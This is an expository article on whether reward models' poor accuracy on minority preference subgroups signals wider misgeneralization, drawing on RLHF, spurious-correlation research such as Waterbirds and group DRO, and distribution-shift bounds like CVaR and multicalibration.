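# Minority Preferences as an Early Warning of Misgeneralization in Aligned Models

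## What does it mean for minority preferences to warn of wider failure?

Companies train conversational language models partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the program rates highly. Developers often judge the program by its average accuracy in predicting choices across all people and topics. That average can be high even when the system does badly for a small group of people or on an unusual kind of request. It is less clear whether such a weakness is a sign of wider failure. A model that serves a small group badly may also be more likely to fail in untested situations or when developers optimize it harder, or the weakness may be limited to that group or kind of request.

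### How comparisons train a language model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name divides into three steps. First, developers take a model that has learned to continue text from the internet and teach it to answer questions by giving it good answers to imitate. Second, they collect preference data. A judge sees a prompt and two responses and picks one, and the developers use many such choices to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single numerical score for a response. Third, the language model responds to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

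Getting from choices to scores takes a statistical model of choice. The usual one dates from 1952 and bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response the judge chose, $y_r$ the response the judge rejected and $r$ the reward model's score. In this formula, the probability that a judge picks a response rises with its lead in score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the comparisons. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a lead of 2 has a loss of about 0.13, and the same pair ranked the wrong way round has a loss of about 2.13, so training penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Every comparison has equal weight. If a group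 supplies one comparison in ten, its average loss counts for a tenth of the overall average, so training will accept a change that worsens the average fit for that group by up to nine times as much as it improves the average fit for everyone else. The score also has to cover helpfulness, honesty and much else, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes as many dimensions "squashed into one number".

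The last step then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same model before this step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first has moved from the second. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. With a small $\beta$ the algorithm is free to chase reward, which is one sense of "optimizing harder". The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and an algorithm that searches for high scores will also find the responses whose scores are too high. Small errors can grow this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a result by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew toward long answers in the preference data.

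One variant of RLHF, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and updates the language model on the comparisons themselves. Lambert explains that RLHF is now just one part of a longer process that includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. But the largest developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that crowd workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", and Google (2026) lists human-preference data in a public summary of its Gemini models' training data.

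### What an average hides

A reward model's average accuracy is the share of all test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the judge chose. If the comparisons are divided into groups, worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of those groups. The subgroup gap is average accuracy minus the accuracy on a given subgroup.

These measures come from research on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data without causing it, and that can fail elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of that field, mentions neural networks that seemed to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks relied on metal tokens in the scans, which varied between hospitals, instead of on signs of the disease. Such a network can look excellent on scans from the hospitals that supplied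 its training data. Using it at a new hospital introduces a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. If the network then fails, it has misgeneralized, meaning that it behaved as intended in training but not after the shift.

Two hypothetical reward models show how an average can mislead about a shift. Suppose 90% of comparisons come from a majority and 10% from a minority.

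| | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority | Average at 90/10 | Subgroup gap | Average at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 49.5 points | 67.5% |
| Model B | 88% | 85% | 87.7% | 2.7 points | 86.5% |

A developer who looks only at the average chooses Model A, which leads by 1.8 points. If the product then becomes popular with the minority and the two groups become equally common, A drops to 67.5% and B only to 86.5%. A smaller shift would also reverse the order. With a minority share of $m$, A scores $95 - 55m$ and B scores $88 - 3m$, so B overtakes A once the minority exceeds about 13.5% of use.

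### Three kinds of preference subgroup

So far, "minority" has meant any small part of the data. A preference subgroup can consist of comparisons made by certain judges, about certain requests, or between responses that differ in a certain way, and a low score has a different explanation in each case.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) proved that a single reward model fitted to groups with different values converges on the average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. So if nine judges in ten always prefer the detailed answer and one always prefers the short one, the fitted probability for the detailed answer is 0.9, a lead of about 2.2 in score. An algorithm that maximizes the score with a small $\beta$ will then produce the detailed answer nearly every time. A similar result appeared in the paper's experiment with film reviews, where most simulated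 judges cared about positive sentiment and a minority cared about brevity. The trained language model wrote very positive text and ignored brevity. Real populations differ over more than style. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models with people's opinions on controversial topics and found the models poorly aligned with several demographic groups. Low agreement with such a group may reflect a flaw in the model, or only that the group disagrees with most other judges.

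Rare kinds of request are different because the judges may agree completely, but the reward model has had few examples to learn from. For instance, speakers of a language with little written material online may easily pick the better of two answers about a tenancy contract. Anthropic says in its system card that "output quality varies by language", and scarce data is one plausible reason.

The remaining kind of subgroup consists of comparisons in which a cue that usually identifies the better answer points to the worse one, regardless of the user or topic. Length is the standard example. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that longer answers are over-represented among the ones judges choose, so a reward model can do fairly well by favoring length. To isolate the exceptions, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected comparisons in which the longer, more heavily formatted answer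 lost. These came from Arena, a platform where users compare anonymous models' answers side by side. Five reward models scored between 20.3% and 50.7% on this set, where guessing would give 50%. Ignorance alone can't explain the lowest score, because that model ranked the losing answer first about four times out of five, as it would if it relied on the cue.

However, people often do prefer more detailed answers, and sometimes ask for them, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out, so a reward model that ignored length altogether might also be wrong. Reward models can also be biased against length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave reward models pairs of correct and incorrect answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and padded some of the correct answers to well over twice their length. An older reward model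 could not tell right from wrong at ordinary lengths, yet usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, overcorrected and scored padded correct answers below short wrong ones. For those models, the comparisons to watch are the ones where the longer answer is better, so a comparison that exposes a shortcut in one reward model can be easy for another.

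Evidence about one kind of subgroup need not apply to another. A reward model that relies on length can fail on any new data where longer answers aren't better. Disagreement over values does not by itself give a similar reason to expect further failures. A model could match the majority's opinions perfectly, score badly with a dissenting minority for that reason, and still match the majority in every new situation. For rare requests, much depends on whether the missing examples would have taught the model something that other unfamiliar requests also require. Even if scores on the Arena comparisons were shown to predict problems elsewhere, that would be a poor reason to expect the same of the demographic gaps that Elle measured.

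### The early-warning hypothesis

A model's poor score on a minority subgroup's preferences warns of wider failure only under two conditions. The same flaw in what the model has learned must cause both the poor score and the later failure, and the flaw must show up in the subgroup score while the average score still looks healthy. Canaries in coal mines met similar conditions, because carbon monoxide harmed both birds and miners but overcame the birds early enough for the miners to leave. A poor subgroup score is not a warning if the group merely disagrees with the majority or if the score is mostly noise. On 100 comparisons, a reward model whose true accuracy is 40% can easily score anywhere from 30% to 50% by luck.

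The early-warning hypothesis is the claim that poor performance on minority preferences predicts failures elsewhere better than average accuracy alone does. For this to be capable of being false, it has to be a claim about many models. Researchers would measure each model's average accuracy and subgroup gap on one dataset, measure its failures on different data, and fit something like

$$\text{failure elsewhere} = a + b \cdot \text{average accuracy} + c \cdot \text{subgroup gap} + \text{error}$$

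The hypothesis predicts that $c$ is positive and that including the gap improves predictions for models not used in the fitting. If $c$ is zero or negative, the hypothesis is false for that kind of subgroup and that kind of failure.

Average accuracy belongs in the formula because weak models tend to do badly at everything. Their subgroup scores would then correlate with their failures elsewhere, but a developer who already knew the average would learn nothing more from them. The useful comparison is between models with the same average accuracy but different subgroup gaps.

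The imaginary models above don't support the hypothesis, because it requires a different kind of data. Model A's accuracy falls to 67.5% only because the mix of the two groups has changed; the groups themselves and A's accuracy within each are the same as before. For the hypothesis to hold, models like A would have to do worse than models like B on data that is new in some other respect, such as prompts on a subject that neither group had asked about, and arithmetic doesn't guarantee that they will.

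*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on social bias, safety, morality and ethical reasoning, and found that scores on standard benchmarks were only inconsistently related to socially aligned behavior. The subgroup gap might predict that behavior better, but this finding doesn't show that it does. The paper also found that some models avoided some stereotypes while reinforcing others, so a combined bias score could hide both tendencies. Subgroup scores can hide similar differences when an evaluator draws the groups too broadly.

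"Elsewhere" can also mean the language model trained with the reward model, and a reward model's errors do not carry over to it in any fixed proportion. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle differing preferences for qualities such as formality and conciseness, did not examine whether reward models that score higher produce better language models. It cites earlier work in which gains on reward benchmarks did not lead to better language models. Researchers would therefore need to test separately whether a reward model's subgroup gap is linked to the trained model's behavior.

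Whether minorities deserve good service does not depend on whether their preferences predict wider failure. Chakraborty and colleagues propose training for the group that the model serves worst, based on an egalitarian principle from social choice theory that does not involve predictions about new data. Someone who gets a poor answer about a medicine because few people write in her language has a complaint today, even if $c$ is exactly zero. The prediction could also hold where nobody has a complaint, since the comparisons in which a short answer beat a long one do not belong to any community. Defending fair treatment as a source of early warning would be risky, because the defense would fail if the warning proved unreliable.

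## Why can a model do well on average and fail a small group?

A wrong rule can have high average accuracy if it gives the same answers as the right rule on most of the data. To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds appear in a forest. The background is a spurious attribute, since a gull in a forest is still a waterbird.

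Each combination of a label (the right answer) and a background forms a group. The 4,795 training images divide as follows.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

A rule based only on the background would get 4,555 of these images (95%) right and the other 240 wrong. Those 240 are distinguishing cases, where the intended rule and a shortcut (a rule that a model has learned from a spurious correlation) give different answers. On the other 4,555 images, a model that recognizes birds and a model that recognizes backgrounds give identical answers. So all the evidence about which rule a model has learned comes from two groups that carry only 5% of the weight in the average. For reward models that rely on length, the distinguishing cases are the Arena comparisons in which the longer answer lost.

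### Training for the worst group

Standard training minimizes the average loss over all training examples. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and, at every step, raises the weight of groups with a high loss so that they count for more in the next update. Someone has to label the groups in the training data, but the finished model doesn't need the labels. Chakraborty and colleagues applied the same idea to human preferences in the training they proposed for the worst-served group.

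Sagawa and colleagues compared the two objectives on Waterbirds and two other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to say whether the celebrity in a photograph is blond. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

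| Dataset and settings | Standard training, average | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
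| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, both kinds of training fit at least 99% of the training examples in every group. A model with almost no loss on any example also has almost no average or worst-group loss, so it is close to optimal under both objectives, and the choice between them makes little difference. That matches the results on CelebA and MultiNLI. The paper describes group DRO as no improvement at these settings, but group DRO is about 17 points ahead on Waterbirds in the paper's reported numbers.

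Standard training and group DRO gave different results once the researchers used strong regularization, which keeps a model from fitting the training data perfectly. They either penalized large weights heavily or stopped training early. The model then had to get some training examples wrong, and under standard training these were mostly in the small groups, which barely affect the average. Group DRO prevented this and lowered average accuracy by at most about three points.

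With early stopping, standard training on Waterbirds produces a model that scores 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group. These scores are very close to the 95% and 0% that a rule that used only the background would get. The model trained at the usual settings scores 3.5 points higher on average and 53 points higher in the worst group.

A developer who tunes a model for the best average performance may even select for some reliance on the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved this for linear regression. To measure reliance, they imagine keeping the background of a picture, swapping in an unrelated object, and checking whether the model's output still varies with the original label. Given enough data, and core features (those that determine the answer) that are uncorrelated with each other, the regularization penalty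 that minimizes average test loss lies in a range where this reliance is above zero and still rises as the penalty increases. This happens because the background carries real information about the answer as long as the test data contain the same correlation.

### Memorizing the exceptions

A model is overparameterized when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. Larger overparameterized models usually have better average accuracy, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that they could be worse for the smallest groups. They trained models of many sizes with a reweighted loss that gave every group the same total weight, then measured error on the worst group, the one with the highest error. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group, while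 networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best overparameterized model.

Their explanation is that training favors the solution that requires the least memorization. Memorizing an example means fitting it through accidental details that don't help with any other example. One of their simulations had 3,000 training examples, 10% of which broke the correlation. The spurious features were very clear, but the core features were so noisy that even the best rule based on them would be wrong about 16% of the time. A large model that used the core features would have to memorize roughly 480 examples, while one that used the spurious features would have to memorize only the 300 exceptions. A small model can't memorize 300 examples, and the reweighted loss penalizes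 errors on them heavily, so it does better with the core features. If half the examples broke the correlation, a model using the spurious features would have to memorize 1,500. In simulations with that split, larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones.

The harm also disappeared when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise, which is good evidence that the shortcut caused it. They proved that sufficiently overparameterized linear models have a worst-group error of at least two thirds, but the proof assumes a more extreme case, in which no more than about one example in 2,000 breaks the correlation.

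Later experiments limited the finding about size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) used ordinary, unweighted training, which is all a developer can do when nobody has labeled the groups. Larger models did not do worse on the worst group in any setup, and on Waterbirds and MultiNLI they did better if they had been pretrained on a different, larger dataset. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) then found that the benefit of size depended on balancing the classes (such as waterbirds and landbirds) suitably. Without that, larger pretrained models did no better or somewhat worse. The models had at most 101 million parameters, far fewer than current language models.

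Pretraining has also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds well above the original 60%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reported 88.9% for a large network with extensive pretraining, and found that models with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy too. The problem remains for weaker models. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the fixed outputs of a small pretrained network, and the classifier got 97.3% of landbirds on land right but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

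### Shortcuts that a model doesn't need

When core features are noisy, a model can predict better by also using the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why models rely on the background even when the object's shape is enough to classify every example correctly. For linear classifiers on such easy tasks, they identified two causes, geometric skew and statistical skew.

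Geometric skew arises because a small group of examples is usually easier to separate than a large one. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels using a shape score, which is positive for cows and negative for camels, and a background score, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and labels the photograph "cow" if the total is positive. Most cows stand on grass, and among so many photographs a few are hard to classify by shape, with a shape score of only 0.2. The few cows on sand include no such hard cases, so their lowest shape score is 1. The same pattern holds for camels, with the backgrounds swapped and the signs of the shape scores reversed.

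Given enough time, standard training of such a classifier approaches the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for the correct class. Using shape alone takes a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. If the classifier also uses the background, weights of 1.67 on shape and 0.67 on background are enough. An awkward cow on grass scores 0.33 + 0.67 = 1, and a clear cow on sand scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. Because these weights are smaller overall, training favors using both features. An awkward cow on sand that appears later scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier calls it a camel.

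Nagarajan and colleagues put limits on the size of the background weight $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$. If $\rho$ is the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to classify all the examples by shape, then

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \;\le\; w_{\mathrm{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 1/5, so the limits are 0.11 and 4. In their data, $\rho$ shrank toward zero as exceptions became rarer, which pushes the lower limit toward 1.

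Statistical skew can occur even when every photograph shows the animal's shape clearly. Suppose every cow has a shape score of exactly 1 and every camel −1, with nine out of ten animals on their usual background. The smallest weights that suffice to classify the animals ignore the background, but training takes extremely long to reach them. At the start, every example has equal influence on the weights. Out of ten cows, all ten raise the shape weight, while nine raise the background weight and one lowers it, for a net of eight. The background weight therefore starts at 80% of the shape weight. As the fit improves, the loss on every example shrinks, and so do the updates that could correct the imbalance.

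With an exponential loss, which makes the calculation easy, the background weight levels off at $\tfrac12 \ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 1.10$. The shape weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. After 100 units of time the background weight is 26% of the shape weight, and after 10,000 units it is still 13%.

To check for this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a dataset with equal numbers of ordinary examples and exceptions, then copied the ordinary ones until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copies add no new points, so they cannot create geometric skew. Networks trained on the copied data still relied more on the spurious cue than networks trained on the original data.

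The statistical-skew example of cows and camels also shows that a model can score perfectly on every subgroup and still rely on a shortcut that causes errors only when the cue gets stronger. The classifier gets every cow on sand right throughout training because the shape weight is always larger than the background weight, so its worst-group accuracy is 100%. But after 100 units of time, it would call a cow a camel if the sand became about four times as strong a cue as it was in training.

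Recent theory extends this picture. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a shortcut to win in a simple linear model:

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

Here $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples that follow the correlation. With a 95% share, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature has to be only about 11% stronger than the core one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studied a small neural network on a task where the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A simpler spurious feature competed with the correct one during training and eventually suppressed it. According to *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), memorization can make this worse, because a model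 that has memorized the exceptions has no training loss left to push it toward a better rule.

### Balancing the data

If models learn shortcuts because exceptions are rare, developers can make the exceptions a larger share of the training data. In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded images until every group was the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 56 images per group, under 5% of the data. An overparameterized network trained on the equivalent subset of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full dataset.

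*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2021) tested this approach against more complicated ones on four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not. Averaged over the four, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for standard training, 78.8% for training on equal-sized groups and 80.5% for group DRO. Balancing was about seven times faster than group DRO and slightly more accurate on Waterbirds, 89.1% to 87.1%. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, where it led by nine points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because the negation words help with only a small part of that dataset.

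Idrissi and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% for standard training on Waterbirds, far above the 60.0% reported in 2019 for the same type of network. They had searched widely over training settings and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate set of images with labeled groups. A narrower search in the 2019 paper reached only 63.7%. When Idrissi and colleagues selected by average accuracy instead, every method's worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points. Low worst-group accuracy can therefore result from how developers chose the final model as well as from the data.

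Balancing classes without balancing the groups within them can lower accuracy on the worst-performing group. Suppose a developer working with Waterbirds knows only which images show landbirds, and discards landbirds at random until there are as many of them as waterbirds. Only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water remain, and LaBonte and colleagues found that this lowered worst-group accuracy. Equalizing group sizes is not enough on its own either, because accuracy also depends on which images are included. *Mind the Tail* (2026) kept the number of images from each group fixed and varied which ones to include. Worst-group accuracy was 64.0% with easy images and 52.2% with difficult ones.

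A remedy that takes less computation is to retrain only the last layer of a finished network on a small balanced dataset. This assumes that the network has already learned the core features but gives them too little weight. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried this on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Newer methods also act on the network's internal representation. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) penalize a classifier for using the directions in that representation that separate backgrounds, and reached 91.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group.

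### What a low score diagnoses

On Waterbirds, a much lower score for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water is strong evidence of a background shortcut, because the researchers chose the backgrounds themselves. But the score also depends on how well the model recognizes birds. Park and colleagues derived a formula in which worst-group error rises with a classifier's reliance on spurious features and falls with its reliance on core ones, so two models with the same poor score could rely on the background to different degrees. Some apparent errors may also be correct predictions, since Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels.

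Results are harder to interpret on datasets that weren't built to study this problem. On CivilComments, the classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* correctly classified only 44.0% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and labeled the rest toxic. It may have learned to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, since the two are correlated in that dataset. But these comments may also be harder to judge for other reasons, for example if they quote an insult to criticize it.

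Chance also affects which group comes out worst, because the worst group is defined as the one with the lowest measured score. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompts for language models, redrew its test data at random many times. The group that originally scored worst stayed worst in fewer than half of the redraws on CivilComments and in about nine out of ten on MultiNLI.

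Even a reliable low score identifies only one shortcut, and a model that ignores backgrounds could still rely heavily on the word "never". There is some reason to expect shortcuts to be connected, because training settings can affect several of them at once. In the 2019 experiments, stopping standard training early lowered worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best remedies on one dataset often did poorly on another. They compared remedies and didn't test whether one failure predicts another, so their result doesn't refute the early-warning hypothesis. It does mean that a score on one shortcut is weak evidence about another until someone has measured both in the same models.

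## When does subgroup performance limit failure under a new distribution?

Some links between a subgroup score and later failure can be proved mathematically, without experiments. The proofs give upper limits on the model's average loss when the data change by no more than a certain amount. How useful these limits are depends on what a developer can safely assume about the change.

### New mixtures of known groups

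The easiest case is new data that contain the same groups in different proportions. If $L_g$ is the model's average loss on group $g$ and $q_g$ is that group's share of the new data, then

$$L_{\text{new}} = \sum_g q_g L_g \;\le\; \max_g L_g$$

Because the groups' shares add up to 1, the average loss can't be larger than the loss on the worst group. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the average loss is the error rate. On Waterbirds, the model trained by group DRO with early stopping was right on 86.0% of its worst group, so apart from sampling error, it would be right on at least that share of any new mixture of the four groups. The model from standard training with early stopping had a slightly higher average accuracy, but its minimum is only 6.7%.

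The developer doesn't need to know the new proportions, but the model's accuracy within each group has to stay the same and the list of groups has to be complete. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) points out that controlling the worst loss among known groups gives no direct control over a group missing from the list. Take the hypothetical Model B, which was right on 88% of the majority's comparisons and 85% of the minority's. Its lowest group accuracy appears to be 85%. But perhaps a tenth of the majority's comparisons are about computer code, and Model B gets all of those wrong and 97.8% of the rest right. Its accuracy would then be zero if the new users asked only about code.

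### Groups that nobody has named

A developer who can't list every group can instead assume a cap on how much more common any example becomes. Let $P$ be the old distribution, $Q$ the new one, and $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ the density ratio, which is how many times as likely $x$ is in the new data as in the old. The cap is $w(x) \le 1/\alpha$, so with $\alpha$ = 5%, no example becomes more than 20 times as likely. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that this is the same as assuming that the new data are a subpopulation that made up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the old data, and the developer doesn't need to know which one.

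The limit takes only a few steps to derive. The new average loss is the old loss $\ell$ weighted by the density ratio. Since $w$ averages to 1 over the old data, subtracting a constant $\eta$ from every loss and adding it back afterwards changes nothing. Replacing negative values of $\ell - \eta$ with zero, and then replacing $w$ with its cap, can only make the result larger:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] = \eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)]$$

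This holds for every $\eta$, so the developer can choose the value that minimizes the right-hand side. That value is the loss threshold above which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the old data lies. The right-hand side is then the average loss over that fraction, a common measure of investment risk called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

For example, suppose that out of ten comparisons, eight have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. The average loss is 0.48. With $\alpha$ = 20%, the worst fraction is the last two comparisons, whose average loss is 2. The formula gives the same answer with $\eta$ = 1, since 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. So if no comparison becomes more than five times as likely, the new average loss is at most 2. It is exactly 2 if the new data consist of the two worst comparisons in equal numbers, so the limit can't be lowered without further assumptions.

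Measuring performance on the worst fraction $\alpha$ also takes more data than measuring average performance. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), reaching the same precision can take about $1/\alpha$ times as many examples, or 20 times as many for the worst 5%.

### Why right-or-wrong scores give a weak limit

Reward models' accuracy comes from right-or-wrong scoring, where every loss is 0 or 1. The worst fraction $\alpha$ then contains the model's errors, plus some correct answers if there aren't enough errors to fill it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give the resulting formula:

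$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\text{average error}}{\alpha}\right)$$

For a model with an average error of 8%, the limits are as follows.

| Largest increase in any example's likelihood | $\alpha$ | Limit on the new error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 16% |
| 5 times | 20% | 40% |
| 10 times | 10% | 80% |
| 20 times | 5% | 100% |

In the last row, 8% divided by 5% is 1.6, so the formula gives a limit of 1, or 100%. This limit rules nothing out, because no model can be wrong more often than that.

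A more serious problem for the early-warning hypothesis is that the formula depends only on the average error. Two models with the same average accuracy have the same limit, however different their subgroup gaps are, so the limit can't justify looking at subgroups when the average is already known.

Knowing that only the mixture of named groups will change can alter both the limits on failure and which model looks safer. Model A, the hypothetical reward model with 95% accuracy on the majority and 40% on the minority, has an average error of 10.5%, compared with 12.3% for Model B. If no example becomes more than five times as likely, the CVaR limits are 52.5% for A and 61.5% for B, so A looks safer. If the developer also knows that only the mixture of the two groups will change, the minority can grow from 10% to at most 50%, and the limits are 32.5% for A and 13.5% for B. Both limits fall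 because the developer has ruled out shifts that make a model's mistakes more common within each group. B now looks safer because so many of A's mistakes are on the minority.

CVaR is more informative when losses can take values between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five models that are each 90% accurate, with at least four of the five right on every example. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha$ = 10%. If a developer picks one of the five at random for each example, the expected loss on any example is at most 0.2, so the CVaR is also at most 0.2.

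Averaging over noise in the judgments can help in the same way. Suppose 8% of judges dissent at random on every comparison, and a reward model always sides with the other 92%. The worst 5% of individual judgments are all errors, so their CVaR is 1. But the expected error on every pair of responses is 8%, and no new mixture of pairs could raise it. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) therefore calculates the expected loss for each input before finding the worst fraction of inputs. This lowers the upper limit on the loss, since it ignores groups that have a high loss only because of random noise.

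To calculate those expected losses, a developer needs either several judgments of the same pair or an assumption that similar inputs have similar losses. Duchi and colleagues proved a guarantee for the second approach that weakens quickly as inputs gain more features, although the method did better in their experiments than the guarantee implies. A developer can also restrict which variables may change. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) presents a method for finding the worst subpopulation that differs from the old data only in variables the user names. For a reward model, a developer might let the topics change within each language while keeping the mix of languages fixed.

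### Multicalibration and unknown populations

A developer can also check a very large number of overlapping groups at once. A reward model's scores imply a probability $p(x)$ that a judge will choose the first of two responses. The model is calibrated if, among comparisons where it predicts 70%, judges choose the first response 70% of the time, and likewise for its other predictions. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every group in a large collection, such as questions in Spanish, questions about medicine, and medical questions in Spanish.

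Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, used a weaker version called multiaccuracy, in which predictions only have to be correct on average in each group:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[c(X)\,(Y - p(X))\big]\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in the collection } \mathcal{C}$$

$Y$ is 1 if the judge chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the error the developer will tolerate. The function $c$ can be 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, or give every example its own weight. An algorithm searches the old data for a $c$ under which the average error of the predictions is larger than $\varepsilon$, corrects the predictions, and repeats until it finds no such $c$.

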